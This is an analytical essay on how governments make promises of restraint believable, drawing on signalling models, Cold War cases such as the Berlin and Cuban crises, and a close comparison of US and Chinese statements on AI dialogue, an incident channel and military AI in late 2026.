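A government whose limit is 0.73, exactly on the line between "loose" and "strict", loses about 0.15 whichever word it uses. If it says "loose", the rival responds with 0.37 and the ally with 0.62, which add losses of 0.13 and 0.01 (the total is closer to 0.15 before rounding). If it says "strict", the rival matches the limit exactly, but the ally overbuilds, at 1.12. Governments with looser limits prefer to say "loose" and those with stricter limits prefer to say "strict", so both the rival and the ally can believe the public statement.

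After calling a limit "loose", the government doesn't tell the rival the exact figure, even though the rival would use it just as the government wants. If the government always gave the rival that figure, it could calm the ally by calling a limit loose without hurting its position with the rival. It would then call every limit loose, and the ally would stop believing it.

On average, the government loses 0.229 if it says nothing, 0.146 with private talk, 0.135 with a public statement and 0.129 with the mixture. The mixture improves on the public statement by less than 5 percent, so most of the benefit comes from saying something true in public.

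A private meeting can also be a public message if others see it happen. Goltsman and Pavlov describe a firm that meets its lender only when business is very good or very bad. The shareholders know about the meeting but not what the firm says there, so they learn that business is unusual but not whether it is good or bad. Similarly, allies who see an American envoy fly to Beijing learn that something unusual is happening, but not what the envoy says.

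A mediator can help when both listeners are biased in the same direction, each by less than 1/2. The best arrangement then gives each listener a separate, deliberately unreliable channel. The mediator sometimes passes on a fixed recommendation regardless of what the speaker reported, which reduces what the speaker can gain by misreporting. Beijing seems very unlikely to accept a mediator who deliberately distorts messages, but Goltsman and Pavlov prove that a long enough conversation among the parties can achieve the same result without one. When the biases are exactly opposite, a truthful public statement is best and a mediator adds nothing.

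Goltsman and Pavlov left for later work the case that worries officials most, a private message that may become public.

### What moved the White House during the Berlin Crisis

Between 1958 and 1963, the Soviet Union repeatedly threatened to end Western access to West Berlin. *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals* (Katagiri and Min, 2018) measures which Soviet signals Washington took seriously, using more than 18,000 declassified documents from the crisis: 3,977 State Department cables reporting what Soviet officials said in private, 10,715 translated public statements and broadcasts, and 3,726 White House documents.

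Katagiri and Min cut the documents into segments of 300 words and coded about 1,900 of these by hand. In the Soviet material, they looked for signs of willingness to use force over Berlin. In the White House papers, they looked for signs that Americans perceived such willingness. They then trained a statistical model on these examples to identify words associated with a threat, and used it to score the remaining segments. To measure actions, they went through 1,601 newspaper articles and found 91 hostile acts. Of these, 81 were detentions or delays of military convoys and transports, and the others included the building of the Berlin Wall.

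In an average week, about 2.5 White House items expressed concern about Soviet resolve. The table shows how much one additional signal changed that number, as a range across versions of the main model.

| One additional signal | Immediate change | Long-run change |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile action | 4.5% to 6.3% | 11.6% to 16.5% |
| Private threat by a senior official | 2.1% to 3.3% | 5.4% to 8.4% |
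| Any private threat | 0.6% to 1.0% | 1.6% to 2.6% |
| Public threat by a senior official | 0.7% to 1.1% | 1.8% to 2.8% |
| Any public threat | −0.4% to −0.2% | −1.1% to −0.6% |

Actions influenced the White House most, and the effects of public threats were statistically indistinguishable from zero. Senior officials' statements were also noisier in public, where their hostility scores (on a scale from 0 to 1) had a variance of 0.029, compared with 0.019 in private. Katagiri and Min attribute the noise to the number of audiences a public statement has to serve. When President Nixon appealed to American voters for support on Vietnam in November 1969, Hanoi also heard the appeal and accused him of "perfidious tricks" to undermine secret peace talks.

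The evidence that private words have more effect than public ones is weaker than the evidence that actions have more effect than either. For senior officials, the estimated effect of public threats is so imprecise that the true effect could be as large as that of private threats. White House staff also read the State Department's cables, so a memo that merely repeated a private Soviet threat could have counted as a sign of alarm.

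The study covers one crisis from Washington's side, so it can't show how Moscow read American statements, or how anyone reads a leader who has to face voters. It also measures threats, not promises of restraint, which a rival has more reason to doubt. Even actions can be misread. In October 1973, during a war in the Middle East, the United States put its forces on worldwide alert to show resolve, but according to Katagiri and Min, many Soviet leaders thought Nixon was trying to distract Americans from the Watergate scandal.

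### Secrecy and public commitment

Katagiri and Min favor private statements because they are clearer. Kurizaki's *Efficient Secrecy* (2007) defends them even though they are less credible. In his model, both leaders have an audience at home. A public threat is more credible, but it also makes backing down more humiliating for the leader who receives it. A private threat lets that leader back down without being punished at home, so it can work as well as a public one.

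Kurizaki's example is the dispute over Alaska's border with Canada. In 1903, Theodore Roosevelt privately let British ministers know that he would impose the American line if a joint tribunal failed to agree. The tribunal's British member voted with the three Americans, and the two Canadians refused to sign the award. Historians disagree about whether the threat swayed the British member. The British government could still present the result as a judge's decision, though this did little to calm Canadians.

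The same argument applies when one government wants another to match its restraint. Suppose China gains 4 by matching an American limit that is real and loses 3 by matching a sham. If Washington demands this in public, Chinese leaders also lose 2 at home for seeming to obey. With a 90 percent chance that the limit is real, matching it is worth 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 3 − 2 = 1.3. If Washington asks privately, Chinese leaders avoid the loss at home, but the chance that the limit is real seems to be only 70 percent. Matching is then worth 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 3 = 1.9, so the private request is more attractive even though it is less believable.

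Private reassurance can also be believable in itself. Yarhi-Milo argues in *Tying Hands Behind Closed Doors* that a leader can sometimes convince an enemy with secret assurances that require no sacrifice. One possible reason is that the enemy can publish them. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, Robert Kennedy told the Soviet ambassador that the United States would remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey, as long as Moscow kept the bargain secret. Publicly, the president promised only not to invade Cuba. When Nikita Khrushchev described the missile bargain in a letter, Robert Kennedy handed it back because a written record could have ruined him if it came out. The Jupiters were gone by the end of April 1963.

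This combined public and private promises, and it worked partly because very few people had to know. A secret limit on AI models would be harder to hide, because the companies that train them would have to know about it.

The case for going public is that only a public promise gives other people a reason to enforce it. In *Audience Costs and the Credibility of Public versus Private Threats*, a survey experiment with 1,203 US citizens, public threats were slightly more effective than private ones because of audience costs. However, the respondents were ordinary citizens, and officials who read diplomatic cables may judge differently.

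*Costly Concealment* (2022) adds that keeping up a cooperative public story can reassure a rival even if the government sacrifices nothing to prove its intentions, because a hostile government would have to hide what it is really doing, which makes it harder to do. A government that has publicly renounced a type of weapon can't openly recruit engineers for it, test it with allies or ask the legislature to fund it, but it could do all of this if it had only promised in private.

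For most promises of restraint, the government does better to state the limit publicly, so that allies and legislators can hold it to that limit. It does better to ask the rival to do the same, and to share technical details that would help an attacker, in private.

### Allies before the rival

An ally that learns of a limit from the news will wonder what else its protector has given up. *To Disclose or Deceive* (Haas and Yarhi-Milo, 2020) examines how states planning to use force decide what to tell their partners. Such a state can collude with its partner, compartmentalize the information, conceal the plan or lie. Its choice depends on the possible consequences of deception and on the partner's intentions and capabilities. A government planning restraint has less to lose from disclosure, since a limit can usually still work if allies hear of it early.

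Consultation is still private talk, and an ally has reason to distrust private assurances. It can check a text, however. If Washington shows Tokyo on Wednesday the exact words it will publish on Friday, any deception will be obvious by the weekend. A workable order is:

1. Weeks ahead, tell the most exposed allies that a limit is under discussion and ask what they would lose. If the rival is helping to write the text, do this before the talks begin.
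2. Days ahead, give those allies and the senior legislators of both parties the final wording.
3. Hours ahead, inform the rival, the remaining allies and the companies that must comply.
4. Publish, with answers ready for the questions that the allies and legislators have already asked.

Every extra day and every extra reader makes a leak more likely. If five allied governments have the text and each has a 2 percent chance of leaking it on any day, the chance of a leak is 18 percent over two days and 64 percent over ten. This is a reason to discuss the idea with allies early but share the text only shortly before the announcement. Early discussions can leak too, as the Biden administration found when its allies' objections on nuclear policy reached the press.

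Donald Trump skipped these steps in Singapore on 12 June 2018. After meeting the North Korean leader, Kim Jong Un, he told reporters that the United States would stop its "war games" with South Korea. This declaration of restraint directly affected South Korea's defense, but the country's defense ministry said it needed to find out what he meant, and the American command in Korea said it had received no new guidance. A week later, the two allies suspended their large August exercise. The announcement gave North Korea a visible concession but also showed Seoul that Washington might trade away part of South Korea's defense without consulting it.

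### Legislators and the choice of speaker

Secrecy often helps talks get started. A Tufts University report of a talk on diplomacy notes that holding early meetings in secret can widen the range of possible agreements, but people at home may feel blindsided if the secrecy lasts too long. Ratification can then fail. Long secrecy also encourages strategic leaks, which may be true or false.

Woodrow Wilson took no senators with him to the Paris peace conference in 1919, and the Senate rejected his treaty. Kennedy's officials did worse, telling congressional committees that there had been no deal over the Jupiter missiles. They avoided the consequences because the secret held for about a quarter of a century. Legislators who fund a limit on AI every year would have many more chances to discover a hidden promise, and a rival would then see them repudiate it.

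The rank of the person who delivers the promise also matters. In the Berlin data, a senior Soviet official's private threat moved the White House about three times as much as private threats in general. But Min warned in 2018 that direct talks between Trump and Kim might be unwise, because talks that begin at a higher level are likely to be less private, and both leaders will perform more for the public. He advised letting lower-level officials settle the issues first. On this view, specialists should negotiate the limit and the president should announce it, because a president's word is the hardest for the government to disown.

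A message is less clear when several people deliver it. Min points out that Trump's angry tweets about North Korea in 2017 and early 2018 appeared alongside more measured statements from his secretaries of state and defense. A drafter can't stop cabinet members from speaking, but can give them all the same two sentences to repeat.

### A joint text or separate readouts

When two governments agree on restraint, they can sign a joint text, or each can publish its own account of the meeting, called a readout. A joint text gives every audience the same words, and neither side can later deny them. But it takes longer to negotiate, and it gives each government a veto over what the other tells its own allies.

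Separate readouts are quicker and let each leader stress what matters at home, but they also make it easy to claim more than the other side accepted. In Singapore, Trump and Kim signed a joint statement that didn't mention military exercises. The next day, North Korean state media reported that Trump had also expressed an intention to lift sanctions as relations improved, while Trump had told reporters that sanctions would stay for the time being. South Korea and Japan had to guess which version was right because the signed text didn't include the disputed promises.

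Governments can combine the two. In the Shanghai Communiqué of 1972, the United States and China each set out their own position on Taiwan in separate paragraphs of a single document. Neither had to endorse the other's view, and each knew beforehand what the other would say. Biden and Xi's 2024 promise about nuclear weapons appeared in each government's own readout. Outsiders could take the match as evidence of a real agreement, which they can't do when a promise appears in only one account.

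Governments that choose separate readouts can exchange drafts before the meeting ends and mark the sentences that must appear in both. They should also compare the translations, since a word such as "control" may sound like a firm duty in one language and general supervision in the other.

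## The United States and China on AI, September to November 2026

American and Chinese officials made several statements about AI between September and November 2026, usually in separate texts or through one side's spokesman. The two governments' written accounts matched almost word for word in September but barely overlapped in November. The most specific promise of the period came from an American official speaking on television in November.

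### From the trade talks to the White House

Both sides were wary that month. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had just published an essay calling for slower AI development and continued American limits on China's chips. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reported that China's foreign ministry condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition".

According to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent worked on a channel for AI incidents in meetings with Chinese officials over the weekend of 19 and 20 September. His counterpart was Vice Premier He Lifeng. By 21 September, China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) had described "candid, in-depth and constructive exchanges" at the talks, which were officially about trade. Trump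 told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, although Bessent had already discussed the incident channel privately with Beijing.

On 24 September, a spokesman for China's commerce ministry said that the two countries had held their first dialogue on AI, and described it as part of their regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Trump posted that AI would be a big topic at his summit with Xi Jinping that day, but that he wanted to leave it "exactly where it is", adding: "That is China's position also." Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) reposted the remark with Bloomberg's summary that Trump expected no moves toward guardrails at the summit.

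Xi then stood beside Trump at the White House and said that both countries had the ability and the duty to manage AI for good and keep its development "always under human control". The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) took this as a sign of some openness to limits. Xi neither endorsed nor contradicted Trump's description of China's position. An official from almost any country could have agreed with Xi's phrase, which, as Roytburg noticed, nearly repeated what speakers had told the UN Security Council the day before.

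The summit's written results came out in two texts. The White House published its *Fact Sheet* (2026) online at about 11:30 p.m. Washington time on Friday, 25 September, and Xinhua published the Chinese announcement, *Urgent* (2026), about six hours later. Both announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents. According to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026), Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, soon wrote that such dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

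### The chip rule, Shenzhen and a television interview

On 16 November, the day Trump left for Asia to meet Xi again, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' access to American AI chips in other countries. China already couldn't buy the best chips, but its companies could rent computing power from data centers that had them. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes two main changes.

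- Suppliers need a license for any data center, anywhere, that serves companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of a standard measure of computing power, or about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips.
- Exporters need a license to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on.

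Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from the second requirement if they file monthly reports. The rule also exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies, which suggests that it is aimed at the training of powerful models. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the aim as undermining the ability of companies in "countries of concern" to train advanced models on American chips.

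Commerce said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told reporters that, in the fellow's experience, this had never happened before. By Commerce's account, the Treasury, which was negotiating the incident channel with Beijing, also helped write the new restriction.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said the two countries should work together against the security risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control", according to the Chinese state news agency account reproduced in Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump asked for more cooperation on "farm products, energy and super intelligence". *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), by Catherine Thorbecke, reports that Trump afterward spoke of "joint guardrails" without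 giving details. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), he said that he and Xi were both very interested in superintelligence but hadn't gone into what it meant.

The next day, Bessent told the business channel CNBC that the leaders had agreed on something much more definite. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing the agreement in three ways:

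- Humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes".
- AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".
- "No major military operation should be launched without a human being involved."

These are different promises. The first could cover a ship's gun that automatically selects which incoming missile to shoot at. The second applies only to what is "major", a term nobody has defined. The third may require nothing new, because commanders already order every major operation. A rival trying to work out what the United States had given up would have to guess which promise Bessent meant.

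Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reported that the agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted on 28 November that neither side had yet explained how the agreement would work. Neither government appears to have published a text on it by early December.

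It is also unclear whether the November dialogue has begun. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported that Bessent announced its start on 11 November. Six days later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) said the talks were still to come and that nobody had said who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. On 24 November, a column by Gilad Abiri in the Chinese news outlet Caixin proposed that the two sides next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. A caption beside it said the next round was set for November. No results seem to have been made public since.

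### The two accounts line by line

The first six rows compare the written texts of September. The last three compare what each side said about Shenzhen.

| Point | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Their status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
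| Their purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Incident channel | Agreed, for "SI incidents" | Agreed, for "AI incidents" |
| Calling AI "super intelligence" | Both leaders agreed to do so | Not mentioned |
| Shenzhen: limits on AI | "Joint guardrails", according to Trump | Xi called for communication, coordination and human control |
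| Shenzhen: military decisions | A human must be involved, according to Bessent | Not mentioned |
| Shenzhen: cooperation on AI | Not in a written text | Trump asked for it |

The American wording is from the fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), and the Chinese wording is from China Military's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

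In September, the White House text and the Chinese list of results had their sentences on AI in the same order and mostly the same words. They differed more on Iran. The White House wrote that Iran could never have a nuclear weapon, while the Chinese list referred to Iran honoring its commitment not to develop one. Officials probably agreed on the AI wording beforehand. Beijing published second and could have copied the wording, but it would still have accepted it by including it in its own list.

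Trump dislikes the word "artificial" because he thinks it makes intelligence sound "fake". The White House announced that both leaders had agreed to the new term, "super intelligence", but the Chinese text kept using the old one. In November, the Chinese account used "super intelligence" only when paraphrasing Trump. If the American side overstated what Xi accepted about the name, readers have some reason to doubt its account of what he accepted about weapons.

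The new term could also cause disputes over what the channel covers. Researchers usually use "superintelligence" to mean a system far more capable than any human, so an American official could argue that an accident with an ordinary model isn't an "SI incident" and needn't go through the channel. The texts wouldn't settle the argument, because neither defines an incident.

The timing of the dialogue is similarly vague. The Korea Times wrote that the "next exchange" might simply be the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen. If so, both governments could say they had kept their word without holding separate talks between specialists.

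A promise about major military action would also be easier to believe in a memorandum signed by officers than in an interview with a finance minister. Bessent runs the Treasury, so he can speak with authority about chips but doesn't command any weapons, and China's commerce ministry treats the AI dialogue as part of the trade talks. The Chinese list of September announced a document better suited to such a promise, a memorandum on crisis communication that the two armed forces would conclude "as soon as possible".

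The two governments' written accounts had differed before. *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (Liu, 2026) compares the readouts from the May summit and finds that Washington advertised deals and Beijing a doctrine, an outcome Liu calls "a mutually useful ambiguity". In May the White House based the relationship on "fairness and reciprocity". By September both governments' texts had "respect, fairness, and reciprocity". The two governments can evidently agree on wording when they want to, which makes the silence about military AI in November harder to dismiss as an oversight.

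### What each audience heard

The intended message of each statement in the rows below is an inference. A blank in the last column means that no reaction is documented, not that the audience was indifferent.

| Audience | Statement that reached it | What it was probably meant to conclude | How it responded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing | Bessent's proposal of an incident channel | Washington wants to keep an accident from becoming a crisis | Announced a first dialogue on 24 September, then put the channel in its own list of results |
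| Beijing | Trump's UN speech and post | The United States will not accept a formal limit | Xi spoke of human control the same day as the post |
| Beijing | The chip rule | Talks about safety will not buy access to chips | |
| Washington | Xi's words on human control, in September and November | China is a responsible partner | Kratsios ruled out global governance; Bessent later announced an agreement on human involvement |
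| US allies | The paired texts of September and Bessent's interview | The danger of an accidental war is falling and America is keeping its lead | |
| Congress and the US public | The UN speech, the post and the chip rule | The president has not traded away the American lead | |
| AI companies | Trump's UN speech | They may build without new rules | Two company leaders asked the Security Council for shared rules the next day; others disagreed |
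| Chip and data center companies | The chip rule | They must know who their foreign customers are | |
| Developing countries courted by China | Trump's UN speech and Xi's words on human control | From Trump, that no world body should run AI; from Xi, that China will develop it safely | Pakistan warned, after Trump's speech, against denying technology in the name of safety |
| Developing countries courted by China | The chip rule | Access to American chips depends on keeping Chinese customers out | |

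Congress had been pressing for the chip rule before it appeared. The House had passed a bill by Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, to extend export controls to rented computing power, and senators were working on tougher bills, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). The rule gave lawmakers much of what they wanted three days before Trump met Xi. Trump seemed to be addressing Beijing when he discussed an earlier delay in restricting chip sales. "We're having a very good relationship with China right now," he said, and he suggested that his commerce secretary may have held back to avoid a "blow up".

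Beijing almost certainly noticed the rule. It cost American companies sales, which makes it harder to dismiss than a speech, and Katagiri and Min found that during the Berlin crisis, actions influenced officials most. But the rule was a costly signal of rivalry rather than restraint. Xi still received Trump on 19 November, and the Chinese account of their meeting doesn't mention chips. Xi may have already taken the rule into account, or decided to raise it privately.

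Some governments received conflicting messages from the United States. Singapore had joined the American political declaration on military AI, and Thailand is a treaty ally, but Washington then put both on a list of countries it doesn't trust with American chips. Press accounts did little to clarify what the two countries had to do. Stan reported that the rule would take effect when the government published it in the Federal Register, while ABC News reported that it had taken effect immediately. Johnson described the first restriction as covering data centers in embargoed countries, but it also appears to cover a data center in Malaysia with Chinese customers.

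In July, China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 members, none of them a major Western democracy, and presented it as a way to share AI. Roytburg counts Pakistan among the founders. A government that heard Trump reject global rules in September and saw his administration ration chips in November would probably find joining more attractive, whatever it thought of Xi's remarks on human control.

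Bessent tried to address nearly every audience in one interview. He gave Beijing and the allies the promise about human involvement. For American voters and companies, he said that US laboratories must keep their lead as the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models. For Congress, he said that the administration had curtailed remote access to chips. He insisted that the military promise had "nothing to do with competition". Chinese officials could hear in the same interview that Washington wanted a human to start any major operation and that it wanted China to stay behind.

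### Mixed messages or political cover

On a skeptical reading, these statements contradict each other too much to show whether the American government meant to limit its AI. Beijing heard that Washington wanted no guardrails, then a dialogue, then no global governance, then "joint guardrails". The specific promises stayed vague wherever precision would have created an obligation. Nobody defined an incident, named an office to answer the phone or wrote down the military agreement. American resistance in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, in the week of the Shenzhen meeting, also supports this reading.

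The other reading is that Trump's tough words protected the talks. A president who has just denounced globalist schemes can set up a hotline with China without looking soft, and the chip rule reassured Congress just before he met Xi. Before the September summit, Samm Sacks, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins, said the leaders didn't need a formal agreement. They "just need to create political space by acknowledging AI poses risks to both countries", she said. Trump's speech and post acknowledged no such risk, so if they created that space, they did it in a different way. The written texts did acknowledge risk, in the phrase "risks and benefits". The American text appeared close to midnight on a Friday, a good time to publish something for Beijing that voters might overlook. But the summit had ended only that day, so the late hour may not have been chosen for that reason.

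The order of events fits this reading fairly well. Bessent discussed the channel before the UN speech, so the speech can't have made the talks possible, but it could have made it possible to announce them, which is when a president needs political cover. Trump also softened his language after the congressional elections in early November, from leaving AI exactly where it was to "joint guardrails".

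The chip rule is weaker evidence for either side than it seems. Bessent's Treasury helped write it, which makes it less likely that one department was undercutting another's diplomacy. The rule also had an obvious domestic cause, which weakens the case that it was carefully timed cover. Days earlier, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned over his ties to a Chinese businesswoman whose former company US officials suspect of diverting chips to China. The administration would have been under pressure to act that week even without Trump's trip.

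Each of the two readings may be right about a different promise. The incident channel survived the hostile speeches, and both governments put it in writing in nearly the same words, which is what we would expect if the cover had worked. Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, saw the summit's crisis mechanisms as an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized" (Wu 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). Unlike the Biden-Xi promise of 2024, the military agreement has no such support. Only the American side has described it, in three versions, so for now a rival or an ally should give it very little weight.

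### What would tell the two readings apart

Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. If China put the promise about military action into its own readout, that would be strong evidence that Bessent had described a real agreement. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that there was a real agreement and that there wasn't. She puts the chance of a written Chinese confirmation in Miami at 60 percent if there was one, and 15 percent if there wasn't. A confirmation would then raise her estimate from 50 to 80 percent:

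0.60 / (0.60 + 0.15) = 0.80.

Silence would lower the probability that the government is sincere only to 32 percent, since 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.85) = 0.32. The inputs are illustrative, but silence is weaker evidence whenever a sincere government has a fair chance of saying nothing.

The Pentagon's overdue revision of its directive on autonomous weapons is another test of Bessent's promise. If the revision requires a person to approve major military actions and defines which actions are major, the promise will have reached the people who must carry it out. If it loosens the existing rules and omits the promise, Bessent's statement will look like a remark made for a television audience.

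The incident channel is easier to judge because it either works or doesn't. Each government could name the office responsible and publish a threshold for using it, such as any intrusion by an AI agent into the other country's government networks.

None of this would show whether Trump's tough words satisfied their intended audience, the members of Congress who distrust China. If those members let the dialogue go ahead and fund its staff, the words may have helped. If they attack it anyway, the president will have alarmed foreign listeners without gaining political leeway at home.

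The best evidence is private. If Bessent warned He Lifeng that a hostile speech was coming and that Beijing should ignore it, the speech was cover. If the speech surprised both Bessent and the Chinese, it was another message for Beijing to interpret. Chinese officials already know whether anyone warned them, and historians may find out from the records of the New York talks.
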